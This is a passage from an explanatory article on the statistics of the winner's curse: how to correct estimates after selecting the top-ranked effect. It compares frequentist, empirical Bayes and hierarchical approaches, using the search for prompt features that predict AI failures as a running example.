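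When the signal is stronger, the correction can be modest. *How to avoid a 'winner's curse' for social programs* (Dizikes, 2024) describes how Andrews and colleagues applied the hybrid method to estimates of economic opportunity in American neighbourhoods. Researchers had used such estimates to choose neighbourhoods where they would help families with housing vouchers move. For children from households at the 25th percentile of income, the simple estimate of the gain in adult income from moving to the selected neighbourhoods was 12.25 percentage points. The hybrid estimate was 10.27, about a sixth lower but still a large gain.

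The same methods can suggest that a high estimate isn't just luck. The JOBSTART job-training programme raised earnings by about $6,500 a year in San Jose but did little in 12 other cities, and a later trial in 12 more cities didn't reproduce the San Jose result. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the San Jose result was probably not just chance, so the programme or its setting may have been different there.

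#### Which guarantee matters?

Statisticians disagree about whether an interval should be reliable for each possible winner or only on average over all the features that might have won. These two standards can give very different results. Suppose one feature wins 90% of the time and its intervals are then right in 97% of cases, while another wins the other 10% of the time and its intervals are then right in only 77%. The intervals are right 95% of the time on average, but much less often when the second feature wins.

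*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) argues that only a conditional guarantee can answer questions about the feature that won. A researcher who has found that negations predict failure, for example, wants to know about negations, not how well intervals perform on average across the features that might have come top. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, adds that a conditional guarantee may also better suit researchers who want p-values.

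The main argument for requiring validity only on average is that it allows shorter intervals. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid interval to people who need only that, and *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) confirms that the hybrid gives up the conditional guarantee. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), which also accepts validity on average, objects that the hybrid interval never quite returns to the ordinary one, even when the winner is far ahead. This seems a minor drawback, since the interval is only about 2% wider with the split of errors used here.

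Its other objection, which matters more for AI failures, is that the hybrid method assumes normally distributed errors with known or estimable correlations. That assumption is poor when a feature accounts for only a handful of failures. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) offers an alternative that can work without this assumption and builds a simultaneous interval only for candidates that could plausibly have won. The paper found that the hybrid's intervals varied a good deal in length from sample to sample and grew longer with more candidates. But in the simulations of *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, which used normal errors, the locally simultaneous intervals were wider on average than the hybrid's in every setting.

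An evaluation team that searches for predictors every month and acts on the top one each time could reasonably accept a guarantee that holds on average across searches. A researcher who publishes a claim about one named feature has more reason to want a guarantee that holds given that this feature was selected. But if the runner-up is close, the conditional interval will be so wide that the researcher learns little from it except that they need more data.

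In a regression, different correction methods may not be estimating the same quantity. The meaning of the coefficient for "contains a date" depends on whether "contains a number" is also in the model. *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) notes that sample splitting and exact conditional methods estimate coefficients within the selected model, while some other methods don't, so the coverage figures of the two groups aren't directly comparable.

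### How do the corrections compare?

The methods give very different answers for the same top feature:

| Method | Further information or assumption | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 4.9 |
| Conditional likelihood | The feature passed a 5% test | 3.4 |
| Conditional on winning | The runner-up is at 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Bootstrap | All 200 features are useless | about 1.4 |
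| Lasso | The penalty is 3.5 points | 1.4 |
| Empirical Bayes, normal | True effects have a spread of 1 point | 1.2 |
| Empirical Bayes, normal | True effects have a spread of 2 points | 2.7 |
| Empirical Bayes, mixture | 10 features have effects of 5 points, the rest have none | 3.5 |

Most of this disagreement comes from the assumptions. An evaluator who has all 200 estimates can check whether a spread of 1 or 2 points fits them, so empirical Bayes is the natural choice. Conditional likelihood is mainly useful to a reader who knows only the winning estimate and the threshold it passed. If the assumed distribution of true effects is right, the empirical Bayes estimate shouldn't need further correction for selection. The next section examines this claim.

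#### Tests on genetic data

Forde and colleagues compared the corrections on the halves of UK Biobank described earlier. They corrected the estimates from one half and used the other half to approximate the true effects. The table shows each correction's mean squared error as a multiple of the error with no correction, for markers that passed the strict genome-wide threshold.

| Data | Conditional likelihood (peak) | Empirical Bayes | Bootstrap | Adjusted p-values |
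|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index, first half | 2.6 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Body mass index, second half | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Height, first half | 3.2 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Height, second half | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Conditional likelihood was worse than no correction in all four cases. Many markers with real effects lie just above the threshold, where the method corrects too much and its estimates vary most. The other methods all helped, and Forde and colleagues found that none was clearly better than the rest.

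Their simulations, with a million markers and samples of 30,000 or 300,000 people, gave similar results. The bootstrap reduced the typical error by 15% on average, while conditional likelihood usually increased it. With a much looser threshold, which admits more weak and useless markers, every method improved on the raw estimates in the real data, and empirical Bayes, the bootstrap and the adjusted p-values cut the mean squared error by about 65–70%.

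The exception was the type 2 diabetes data, where every correction made the estimates worse in the half whose markers mostly had larger effects on retest. That half had only two independent signals, and a method that is right on average can easily be wrong about two. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent significant findings before trusting the corrections to help. The earlier list of 200 prompt features would produce only 17 or 18, many of them false. A simple normal model might work with fewer, since it only has to estimate the spread, but it can't be relied on for any particular feature.

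#### Near-ties and clear leaders

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) simulated experiments that compare two options and keep the better one, with 20 to 100 observations in total. When the options were equally good or nearly so, the raw estimate of the winner was clearly too high, and cross-fitting removed almost all of the bias. Some bootstraps overcorrected. One version, which used resamples of as few as 7 observations out of 100, produced estimates that were too low on average.

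When one option was better by 0.8 standard deviations of the individual outcomes, the raw estimate needed no correction. The better option was nearly always selected, so there was little bias to remove, and correcting the estimate or splitting the data only added noise. With 50 observations per option, that gap is 4 standard errors of the difference. In the running example, an equivalent gap between two independent features would be about 10 points, so searches for prompt features will mostly be in the range where correction matters.

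The least biased method often wasn't the most accurate. For exact ties, Berman and colleagues recommend empirical Bayes for estimating the winner's value with a small mean squared error, although cross-fitting had less bias. They make the same recommendations for simulations based on a commercial testing platform, with 2 to 10 options and a mix of small and zero effects. For confidence intervals, they mostly favour their own new method, which tests whether the leaders are nearly tied and adjusts its cut-off accordingly. With yes/no outcomes, its coverage stayed close to 95%, while coverage for the hybrid method and sample splitting was too low in small samples. The new method is therefore worth trying on failure rates, but the evidence so far comes from its designers.

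Berman and colleagues also separate the error in the top feature's estimate from the *regret*, the loss from picking the wrong feature. Suppose the top feature's estimate is 4.9 points, its true effect is 2, and the largest true effect on the list is 3. The estimate is 2.9 points too high, and the regret is 1 point, the difference between the two true effects. Adjusting the estimate afterwards can't reduce the regret. Splitting the data increases it on average, because the choice then depends on fewer observations. A developer who only has to decide which weakness to work on first should therefore rank the features on all the data. They need a corrected estimate only when they have to decide whether the weakness is large enough to be worth fixing.

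## Do Bayesian estimates need correcting for selection?

If true effects have a spread of 1 point, empirical Bayes lowers the top feature's estimate from 4.9 points to 1.2. The calculation doesn't use the fact that this feature ranked first out of 200, and many Bayesian statisticians would say no correction for that is needed.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how large the true effect is likely to be before anyone sees the data. The data turn the prior into a *posterior*, which describes how large the effect is likely to be afterwards. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid argued, in *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference*, that selection leaves the posterior unchanged. His argument has three premises:

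1. The posterior takes account of all the data.
2. The choice of feature depended only on those data.
3. A posterior doesn't change when someone learns a fact that they could already work out from the data.

Let $y$ stand for all 200 estimates and $S$ for the fact that this feature came top. Anyone who knows $y$ also knows $S$, so

$$p(\beta \mid y, S) = p(\beta \mid y)$$

The posterior for the winner is therefore the same as if the evaluator had named that feature in advance.

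The problem arises with a *flat* prior, which treats every possible effect as equally likely. The posterior then centres on the raw estimate of 4.9 points, and its 95% interval is the same as the ordinary confidence interval. That interval is misleading for the best of 200 features, so it is hard to see why it would be acceptable as a Bayesian result.

Dawid argued that Bayesian estimates don't need correcting for selection, and that when they seem to, the problem is the prior. A flat prior is less neutral than it seems, because it gives an effect between 40 and 41 points as much weight as one between 0 and 1. Rasines and Young (2020) point out in *Bayesian Selective Inference* that selection bias is small when true effects are large, so using a very wide prior amounts to assuming that no correction is needed.

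### Why the other 199 features can be irrelevant

The number of candidates makes no difference to a Bayesian estimate, which may seem strange even when the prior is sensible. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, explains this using the choice of the most active of several drugs. If we know that the drugs' true effects follow a normal distribution, and know its mean and spread, we already know as much about drugs in general as we could learn by measuring thousands of them very precisely. Results for nine other drugs add nothing to that. As Senn put it in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012), a prior can be vague about one effect and still be "infinitely informative" about itself.

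He checked the result by simulation, with errors twice as large as the spread of true effects. In half the runs he picked one of ten drugs at random, and in the other half the one with the highest estimate. In theory, the expected true effect is 0.20 times the estimate in both cases. The simulation gave 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for those with the highest estimates.

The other candidates do matter if we are unsure of the prior's mean. Senn supposes that the drugs belong to a chemical class whose average effect is unknown. In one of his examples, the top drug has an estimate of 3 and the others average 1. With a fully known prior, the posterior mean for the top drug is 2, however many others there are. With 100 drugs and an unknown class average, the other results lower the posterior mean if most of the variation in true effects lies between classes. It is about 1.6 when differences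 within a class account for a fifth of the variance, and about 2.2, slightly higher than with the known prior, when they account for three quarters. In both cases, once all the estimates are taken into account, knowing that the top drug's estimate is the largest does not change its posterior mean.

### When selection has to enter the calculation

Dawid's first premise fails when someone sees only the highest estimate. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, work out what happens in Senn's model when the other estimates are missing. In one case, the highest of ten estimates is 3.25. A reader who ignores the selection gets a posterior mean of 0.65, while one who accounts for it gets 0.40.

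This happens because selection depends on how the candidates differ. In this example, all ten candidates share half of the variance in true effects but none of the error, so winning is more a sign of luck than of quality. If the errors were shared more than the true effects, ignoring selection would make the answer too low. Ignoring selection and accounting for it give the same answer only if effects and errors are shared to the same degree, as when they are all independent.

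Selection also matters when someone measures the same effect several times and reports only the best result. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), Senn imagines splitting 200 measurements of one treatment into ten samples of 20 and reporting the highest average. A Bayesian has to allow for this selection, because all ten samples measure the same true effect and the nine unreported ones contain information about it. An evaluator would create the same problem by testing one prompt feature on ten batches of prompts and publishing only the result from the best batch.

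Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, generalizes this by distinguishing "random" from "fixed" effects. An effect is random if each attempt draws a new true effect along with new data, and fixed if the true effect stays the same while someone draws new data until a result passes the selection criterion. A search through 200 features, each tested once, is close to the random case. The fixed case would arise if one team after another tested whether negations predict failure, until one got a significant result and published it.

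Let $\pi(\beta)$ be the prior, $f(b \mid \beta)$ the ordinary likelihood of the estimate, and $P(\beta)$ the probability that a feature with true effect $\beta$ passes the test, which is its power. The two posteriors are

$$\text{random:}\quad p(\beta \mid b) \propto \pi(\beta)\,f(b \mid \beta), \qquad\qquad \text{fixed:}\quad p(\beta \mid b) \propto \frac{\pi(\beta)\,f(b \mid \beta)}{P(\beta)}$$

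In both cases the likelihood of an estimate that has passed is $f(b \mid \beta)/P(\beta)$, the conditional likelihood of the previous section. In the random case, features with large true effects pass more often, so the prior for the features that passed is proportional to $\pi(\beta)P(\beta)$, and the two factors of $P(\beta)$ cancel in the posterior. In the fixed case every feature passes eventually, so the prior is still $\pi(\beta)$ and the posterior keeps the division by the power, $P(\beta)$.

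Yekutieli gives an example in which students' ability and the errors in their exam marks both have a standard deviation of 1, and a mark above zero earns a place at college. For a randomly chosen college student with a mark of 1, the best prediction of ability is 0.5. If every student could instead resit the exam, with the same ability, until they got a mark above zero, the prediction for a mark of 1 would be 0.10.

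The difference is also large for the top feature, which has an estimated effect of 4.9 points. With a prior spread of 2 points and a 5% significance test, the posterior mean is 2.7 points if the effect is random and about 1.7 if it is fixed.

Because it can be hard to tell which case applies to a published finding, Rasines and Young recommend always dividing by the probability of selection. They also show that an unadjusted posterior can do badly for particular true effects even when the prior is correct. In their example, the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate has an error variance of 0.2, and only positive estimates are selected. If the true effect is −0.5, about 13% of estimates are positive, and the 90% intervals around those contain the true effect only about 57% of the time. Averaged over all the effects the prior allows, the intervals still contain the true effect 90%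 of the time.

As with the intervals in the previous section, the choice depends on whether a guarantee on average is enough. But the extra correction can go too far. In the example above, if the evaluator tested 200 different features once each and the prior is right, 2.7 points is the correct answer and 1.7 is too low.

### Do hierarchical models replace corrections for multiple tests?

A *hierarchical model* treats the 200 true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the effects. Gelman, Hill and Yajima argued in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012) that such models make most of the usual adjustments unnecessary. A hierarchical model pulls the estimates towards each other, so fewer of them look impressive, whereas a Bonferroni correction leaves the estimates unchanged and requires stronger evidence.

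The formula for normal effects shows how this works. Let $B = \tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ be the fraction of the estimate that remains after shrinkage. The posterior has mean $Bb$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{B}$, so its 95% interval excludes zero only if

$$|b| > \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{B}}$$

With a standard error of 1.79 points and a spread of 1 point, the estimate has to be more than 7.2 points from zero, which is stricter than the Bonferroni cut-off of 6.6 points for 200 tests. With a spread of 2 points, the threshold falls to 4.7 points. The threshold depends on how large real effects usually are, which seems more relevant than the number of features an evaluator tried, which the formula doesn't include.

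The main objection is that all of this protection comes from the prior. In a comment prompted by Senn's 2013 article, Dawid himself said that choosing what to estimate after seeing the data can make a Bayesian answer much more sensitive to the prior. A hierarchical model estimates the prior's spread, but someone still has to choose the prior's shape and which features to group together.

Using a prior from a large outside database still requires this decision. Van Zwet and colleagues propose using the 23,747 medical trials described earlier as a prior for new trials. That prior would lower the top feature's estimate from 4.9 points only to about 3.5, whereas a prior for a list of features whose true effects have a spread of 1 point would lower it to 1.2. They expect some statisticians to object even to treating a new medical trial as another member of the database. The objection is much stronger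 for a prompt feature that someone added to a list on a guess.

### A simulation with right and wrong priors

A small simulation shows how much the prior matters. It draws true effects for 200 features from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, then adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.79 points to each. It keeps the ten features with the highest estimates and calculates their posteriors under several priors, all centred on zero. The table gives the averages that many repetitions would approach, which follow from the properties of the normal distribution.

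| Prior | Average posterior mean, top ten (points) | Posterior mean, top feature (points) | Share of top-ten 95% intervals that contain the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (spread of 1) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 95% |
| Too wide (spread of 3) | 3.1 | 4.2 | 84% |
| Flat | 4.2 | 5.6 | 63% |
| Too narrow (spread of 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 58% |

The true effects average 1.0 point for the top ten and 1.3 for the top feature, so estimates from the correct prior need no further adjustment. The flat prior reproduces the raw estimates, which are about four times too high. The prior with a spread of 3 removes only about a third of the inflation in the top ten. The result for the correct prior agrees with van Zwet and Cator's proof that, with a correct normal prior, the average error in an effect's estimated size disappears as the selection threshold rises.

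Checking the intervals for all 200 features wouldn't reveal the problem, because 95% of the flat prior's intervals contain the true effect, as do about 97% of the intervals from the prior with a spread of 3. The intervals that miss it are concentrated among the features that the evaluator is most likely to report.

Yekutieli found the same pattern in a larger simulation of 100,000 effects, most small and a few large. He selected 932 with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The flat prior's 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.1% of all the effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones, compared with 95.3% of the selected ones for the correct prior.

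He also tried a flat prior with the correction for selection. For an effect estimated at 3.40, this gave a posterior mean of 1.88, close to the 1.68 from the correct prior. For another, estimated at 5.59, it gave 5.48, while the correct prior gave 4.59. Unlike the selection correction, the correct prior accounts for how rare such large effects are.

### Recording every candidate

Like empirical Bayes, these methods need the estimate and standard error for every feature the evaluator tried, including those that looked useless. These results are part of the data in Dawid's first premise, and they let the evaluator check a prior chosen in advance. In the simulation, under a prior with a spread of 3 points, the 200 estimates should have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The actual figure would be close to 2.05, so the prior would clearly be too wide.

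The record should also show which entries are versions of one feature or repeated tests of it, and include results that a company or research team keeps private. *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints* discusses whether a drug company that publishes an experiment only when it has few failures should reveal its other experiments. If the company reveals them, readers can use all the results and need no special correction; otherwise they have to know the rule for publication. García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, call the problem ill-posed when the selection rule is completely unknown.

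Even a careful record can miss some of the selection. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* explains that a researcher who runs only one test can still make choices that depend on the data. For example, an evaluator might read some failures, notice that several contain dates, and then test only "contains a date" on the same prompts. The record would contain one candidate, but different failures would have suggested a different one. A prior fitted to the recorded candidates can't account for features that the evaluator ruled out by eye.

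### Meta's hybrid method

Researchers at Meta have tried to make the estimates less dependent on the prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, deal with online experiments, in which a company tests changes to a product and keeps those that seem to work. Ordinary shrinkage uses one prior variance $\tau^2$ for every experiment. Their method multiplies it by a separate factor $\lambda_i$ for each experiment $i$:

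$$\beta_i \sim N(m_0,\ \lambda_i\tau^2), \qquad \lambda_i \sim \text{InverseGamma}\left(\tfrac{a}{2}, \tfrac{b}{2}\right)$$

Here $m_0$ is the prior mean, and $a$ and $b$ are settings that control how much the factors vary ($b$ is no longer an estimate). An unusually large estimate makes a large $\lambda_i$ more plausible, so the method shrinks that estimate less. To speed up computation, the method can set $\lambda_i$ to its most probable value and then use the ordinary shrinkage formula.

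In the earlier list of 10 real features and 190 useless ones, an estimate of 7.8 points should fall to 5.0, but a single normal prior lowers it to 2.2. With $m_0 = 0$, the same $\tau^2$ as that prior and $a = b = 4$, the hybrid method gives about 3.7 points, which is closer to 5.0. With $a = b = 1$ it gives about 5.8, so the result still depends on the prior, now partly through $a$ and $b$.

Mudd and colleagues simulated priors with the wrong mean, true effects with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and selection that also depended on a second outcome missing from the analysis. Ordinary shrinkage did best when its prior was correct, but the hybrid method held up better when the prior was wrong and beat the raw estimates in every setting.

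They then compared the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated. The hybrid method's average absolute error was 21% lower than the raw estimates' and 10% lower than ordinary shrinkage's. This is encouraging, but the paper gives no margin of error for these differences. The raw estimates' 90% intervals also had 92% coverage, so selection can't have distorted these estimates as badly as it distorts those at the top of a list of 200 mostly useless features. A search for predictors of AI failure would be a harder test of the method.
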